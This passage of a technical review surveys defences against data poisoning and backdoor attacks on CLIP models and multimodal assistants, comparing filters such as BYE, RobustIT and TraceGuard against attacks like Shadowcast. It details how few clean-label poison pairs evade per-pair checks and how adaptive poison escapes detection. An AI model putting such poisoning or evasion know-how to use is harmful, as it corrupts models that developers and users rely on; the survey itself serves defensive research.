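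*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) repaired models that had already learned a backdoor by training them further on 100,000 clean pairs, with added objectives that pull each image towards an altered copy of itself and each caption towards a reworded copy. Adding the trigger to a photo moved its features by an average distance of 1.62 in a poisoned model and 0.57 after the repair, close to the 0.4 in a model trained on clean data. The method needs clean data, though. Yang and colleagues warn that if some poison remains in the data, the repair can strengthen the backdoor, because grouping the pictures that contain the trigger makes them easier to link to the false captions.

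CleanCLIP wasn't designed for attacks without a trigger. In *Semantic Shield*, Ishmam and Thomas (2024) tried to defend against attacks with and without triggers. They had a language model list the visible elements a caption implies, such as paws and whiskers for a cat. Training then limits the attention the vision encoder gives to parts of the picture that match none of these elements, and gives less weight to pairs that match poorly overall. A photo of the Orvane kettle captioned "gas camping stove" should lose influence because it shows no burner or gas cartridge.

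None of these methods carries over directly to assistants. RoCLIP can swap captions because CLIP only has to score how well a text fits an image. An assistant has to learn the answer to a particular question about a particular picture, and the answer for a similar picture would often be wrong. CleanCLIP and SafeCLIP protect the encoders, but if the vision encoder is frozen, the false association forms in the connector and the language model. SafeCLIP and Semantic Shield also rely on a mismatch between picture and caption, which a clean-label pair doesn't have. They could still help a developer protect an encoder trained from scratch against mismatched pairs.

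### Defences for instruction tuning

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, built a filter called BYE, for "Believe Your Eyes". It uses the way an assistant distributes its attention over a picture. When LLaVA-1.5 begins an answer, each layer of its language model gives the 576 visual tokens weights a₁ to a₅₇₆, which BYE scales to add up to 1. BYE then computes the entropy of these weights:

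H = −Σₜ aₜ log aₜ

Entropy is higher when attention is spread more evenly across tokens. With four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Rong and colleagues found that a backdoored assistant concentrates its attention on the trigger and gives little to the rest of the picture.

To use BYE, the developer first fine-tunes the assistant on the suspect data and computes the entropy for every training example. In some layers, the values form two separate groups. BYE removes the low-entropy group, and the developer retrains the assistant on the rest. On a set of science questions, this cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 97% to 0.05%.

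However, the trigger in that test was a black square, and the researchers poisoned 10% of the data. They also tried squares in random positions, a checkerboard and several patches at once, but they did not test an attack without a trigger. Shadowcast spreads its hidden changes across the whole image, so the assistant has no small spot to concentrate on and the entropy would probably be normal. Fifty poison pairs among several thousand examples might also be too few to form a recognisable second group.

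*Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustIT, which changes the training process and leaves the dataset as it is. During training, RobustIT randomly flips images, shifts their colours and rewords the text, and it penalises the model when its internal features change in response. This makes an exact trigger pattern a poor predictor of the answer. RobustIT also suppresses channels in the connector that respond unusually strongly. Xun and colleagues tested it on the assistant Otter against seven attacks with triggers, each at a poison rate of 1%. On one photo collection, it reduced VL-Trojan's success rate from 99.1% to 0.4%. In a separate test, training took 14% longer with RobustIT.

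That study didn't include an attack without a trigger either, but *TraceGuard* later tested RobustIT against Shadowcast and MP-Nav, the version of Shadowcast with better-chosen concepts and pictures. RobustIT lowered their success rates by 89.5 and 94.3 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on clean tasks by 13.7 and 36.8 points. The strong protection is surprising, since Shadowcast survives random resizing and cropping. RobustIT may have kept the model from learning much from the data, including the poison. In the same series of tests, it lowered clean performance on the VL-Trojan data by 92.4 points, whereas Xun and colleagues had found that it slightly improved the captions. The settings may therefore not have suited the method.

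*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a trigger. It relies on the fact that a backdoored model tends to repeat the same answer when part of the picture changes. An assistant that has learned to call the Orvane kettle a stove would probably not show this pattern, because it treats the kettle like any other object.

### Why checking each pair separately fails

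Dataset builders commonly score every pair with a CLIP model and drop those whose image and text match worst. This works well against visible mismatches. In *TraceGuard*'s tests, such a check found every poison pair from Carlini and Terzis's attack on single photos. A Shadowcast pair, however, gets an ordinary score because its caption fits what a person would see in the image, and a CLIP model the attacker didn't target responds mostly to that visible content.

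The table shows how well several defences worked against Shadowcast. VDC uses a vision-language model to check whether the text matches the picture. The density filter flags examples with unusually few or many close neighbours in a CLIP model's feature space.

| Defence | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in attack success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity check | 0% | 5.2% | −0.2 points | +0.5 points |
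| VDC | 14% | 23.4% | −0.2 points | +1.7 points |
| Density filter | 50% | 5.0% | +0.5 points | +0.8 points |
| RobustIT | removes no data | removes no data | −89.5 points | −13.7 points |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 7.4% | −97.0 points | −18.8 points |

VDC did worse than chance. Throwing out 23% of the data at random would have caught about 23% of the poison.

The density filter removed half of the poison pairs, but the attack stayed as strong as before. If the researchers planted about 100 pairs, about 50 were left after filtering, which was enough for the attack to succeed in the original Shadowcast study. To stop such an attack, a filter has to find almost all the poison pairs.

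*DPOison-VL* reports similar difficulties in preference tuning. Filters based on CLIP features struggled to tell poisoned images from clean ones, and geometric changes to the images didn't reliably stop the attack.

### What the poison pairs have in common

TraceGuard is based on something the attacker can't easily avoid. A few poison pairs have to outweigh far more clean data, so their effects on the model must add up. For one layer of the model, the researchers express how strongly two training examples *i* and *j* push in the same direction as a product:

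⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ = ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩ × ⟨δᵢ, δⱼ⟩

Here *g* is the gradient, which determines how an example changes the layer's weights, *h* is the layer's input for that example, and δ describes how the layer's output should change to fit the example. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point the same way. Two poison pairs reinforce each other if they have similar features and both train the model to output the word "stove". The same consistency made Nightshade effective. An attacker who makes the pairs less alike to hide them therefore risks weakening the attack.

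Before training, the developer has no gradients and doesn't know which pairs are poison. TraceGuard therefore uses a ready-made CLIP model to compute six substitute measures. One counts how often a phrase recurs in the dataset. Another tests whether deleting a phrase makes a text more like the texts paired with similar images. The other four test whether a pair's neighbours by image differ from its neighbours by text. Clean pairs about one subject also resemble each other, but their images and texts usually have the same neighbours.

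One of these four measures, *neighbour support*, is:

Sᵢ = (1/k) × Σⱼ sim(textᵢ, textⱼ)

The sum runs over the *k* pairs whose images are most similar to image *i*, and sim is the cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings. TraceGuard uses ten neighbours, but this example uses three. Suppose a poison pair has a picture and caption of a camping stove, but hidden changes to the picture place it among photos of the Orvane kettle. If its caption has similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25 to the captions of those photos, its neighbour support is 0.25. A real photo of the kettle, with similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, has a support of 0.75. The poison pair is suspicious because of its low support, even though its caption fits its picture.

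The filter works only if its CLIP model responds to the hidden changes somewhat as the assistant's encoder does. If CLIP instead places the picture among other camping stoves, the support will be high and the filter will miss the poison pair.

A related measure was the best at detecting Shadowcast pairs. It compares the pairs reached by going first to a similar image and then to a similar text with those reached in the opposite order. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, it flagged 90% of Shadowcast pairs.

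When the researchers weakened the link between the two concepts, the same number of Shadowcast pairs became less effective and harder to distinguish from clean data. This suggests that TraceGuard detects something the attack needs, not just the presence of 100 pictures of one subject. A more direct test would be to add 100 unaltered, correctly captioned photos of Biden and check whether they stay in the dataset.

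### From suspicion to removal

No single measure exposed every attack, and unusual clean pairs can also have extreme values. TraceGuard therefore uses the measures to rank the whole dataset in five ways and counts how many rankings put each pair in the top 10%. It then picks one ranking whose top pairs also rank high in the others, and chooses how far down that ranking to remove pairs.

For each fraction *p* that it considers removing, TraceGuard subtracts the average count outside the cut from the average count inside it. It calls this difference *c* and chooses the cut with the largest value of:

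p × (c − 2)

Suppose the pairs in the top 5% appear in 4 of the 5 rankings on average, and all other pairs appear in 0.3. The difference is 3.7, and the formula gives 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.085. Widening the cut to 10% might lower the averages to 2.9 inside and 0.2 outside, which gives 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. TraceGuard would then choose 5%, without the developer needing to know the poison rate.

This initial cut can be poor, so TraceGuard also searches for a more clearly defined group of pairs. The group may be all the pairs containing a phrase that is common among the suspects but rare in the dataset, or a small group that scores highest on one measure, with a sharp drop to the next score. With MP-Nav, the initial cut caught only 5% of the poison and discarded 20% of the clean data. After the second search, TraceGuard caught all of the poison and discarded 4.4% of the clean data.

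### Attack success after retraining

Across 19 attacks on CLIP-type models, assistants and separate vision encoders, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In models trained on the remaining data, the attack success rate, or a similar measure, was at most 1% for 13 of the attacks and at most 10% for 17.

These low success rates are evidence for TraceGuard only where the attack worked without a defence. Filtering cut the success rates of Shadowcast and MP-Nav from well over 90% to 0.2% and 0.8%. Two of the other attacks barely worked even without filtering. CorruptEncoder, an attack on vision encoders, succeeded 0.02% of the time, and CBV, the clean-label backdoor, succeeded 4.4% of the time, far below the 84% to 88% reported in its own paper.

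Detecting most of the poison may not stop an attack on a single photo, because a few remaining pairs can be enough. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, the improved attack on single photos, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93% to 94%. In a separate run, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

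In the Shadowcast test, filtering lowered accuracy on the clean task from 90% to 72%. Removing only the poison and keeping every clean pair gave an even lower accuracy, 69.5%, so the loss of good data does not seem to explain the drop. Removing the same number of clean pairs at random left accuracy at 93%. The poisoned model was therefore better at the clean task than a model trained on clean data alone.

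*TraceGuard* concludes that removing the poison itself changes what the model learns. If the clean task included naming the destination concept, a simple explanation would be that training on many captions that mention Biden also helps the model name Biden correctly. Whatever the cause, the fair comparison is with the model trained without any poison, and compared with that model, TraceGuard's mistakes did no visible harm in this test.

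### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard's results depend heavily on the encoder. All the results above come from one CLIP model. With two others, TraceGuard caught only 2% and 3% of the Shadowcast pairs. It caught all of them with SigLIP, while discarding the usual share of clean data, and with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, but there it discarded half of the clean data. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell in advance which encoder will reveal it.

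TraceGuard also had trouble when poison was scarce. In tests of BadCLIP++ at four poison rates between zero and 5%, it missed all the poison each time and still discarded 10% of the dataset. But it caught every BadCLIP++ pair in the main comparison, apparently at a poison rate of about 0.3%, so the poison rate can't be the only factor.

This leaves a large gap in the evidence on few-sample attacks on assistants. The Shadowcast test used a poison rate of nearly 3%, hundreds of times higher than the rate for 50 poison pairs in LLaVA-1.5's full instruction data. Computing time wouldn't prevent a test at the lower rate, since the main steps took three to four hours on a dataset of nearly 600,000 examples.

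Attackers who know how TraceGuard works can adapt to it, with mixed success. In one backdoor attack on image search, TraceGuard caught all of the original poison but only 13% of the adapted poison, which was about as effective. Adapted versions of MP-Nav either didn't escape detection or lost nearly all their effect. A dataset may also contain poison from several attackers. In a test that mixed four attacks on CLIP, TraceGuard found most of the poison from three and almost none from the fourth.

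Finally, TraceGuard removes data even from clean datasets. It discarded 5% to 10% of the pairs in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of those in a clean mixture. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions but only about 6% of those from one part of COCO. A developer therefore can't treat a removal as evidence of tampering, and the average loss of 5.4% on poisoned datasets is no more than TraceGuard would remove from many clean ones.

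### The cost of finding 50 poison pairs

If TraceGuard removed 5.4% of the clean examples in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, the developer would lose about 36,000 (0.054 × 665,000) to remove perhaps 50 poison pairs. That is about 720 clean examples for each poison pair, assuming TraceGuard finds them all. At the 7.4% rate from the Shadowcast test, the developer would lose about 49,000. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which has 22 million examples, 5.4% would be about 1.2 million.

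If people reviewed the removed examples and put the good ones back, they would also put back clean-label poison, because those pairs look correct. A large company could easily do the review, since checking 36,000 examples at ten seconds each would take 100 hours.

The loss hardly matters for common subjects, since a dataset with 5,000 pictures of dogs still has plenty after losing 270. The risk is greater for an obscure product, because correct pairs about it can look a lot like a poison set. Suppose the dataset has 50 clean pairs that show the Orvane, with similar photos and captions that repeat a name found almost nowhere else. If enough of these pairs end up among the suspects, TraceGuard's search for rare shared phrases could remove every example that contains the word "Orvane".

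*TraceGuard* acknowledges that rare clean examples can have extreme values, but doesn't report how removals vary with a concept's rarity. The closest evidence is that, in clean Conceptual Captions data, the method removed 43% of the pairs in the top 10% on at least three of its measures, compared with 5% of all pairs. In clean COCO data, the difference was small or reversed.

If the filter removed 43% of the clean Orvane pairs, about 28 would be left. If it also missed an attacker's 100 poison pairs, as it did with some encoders, the concept share would rise from 200% to about 350%, so filtering would make the attack on the kettle easier.
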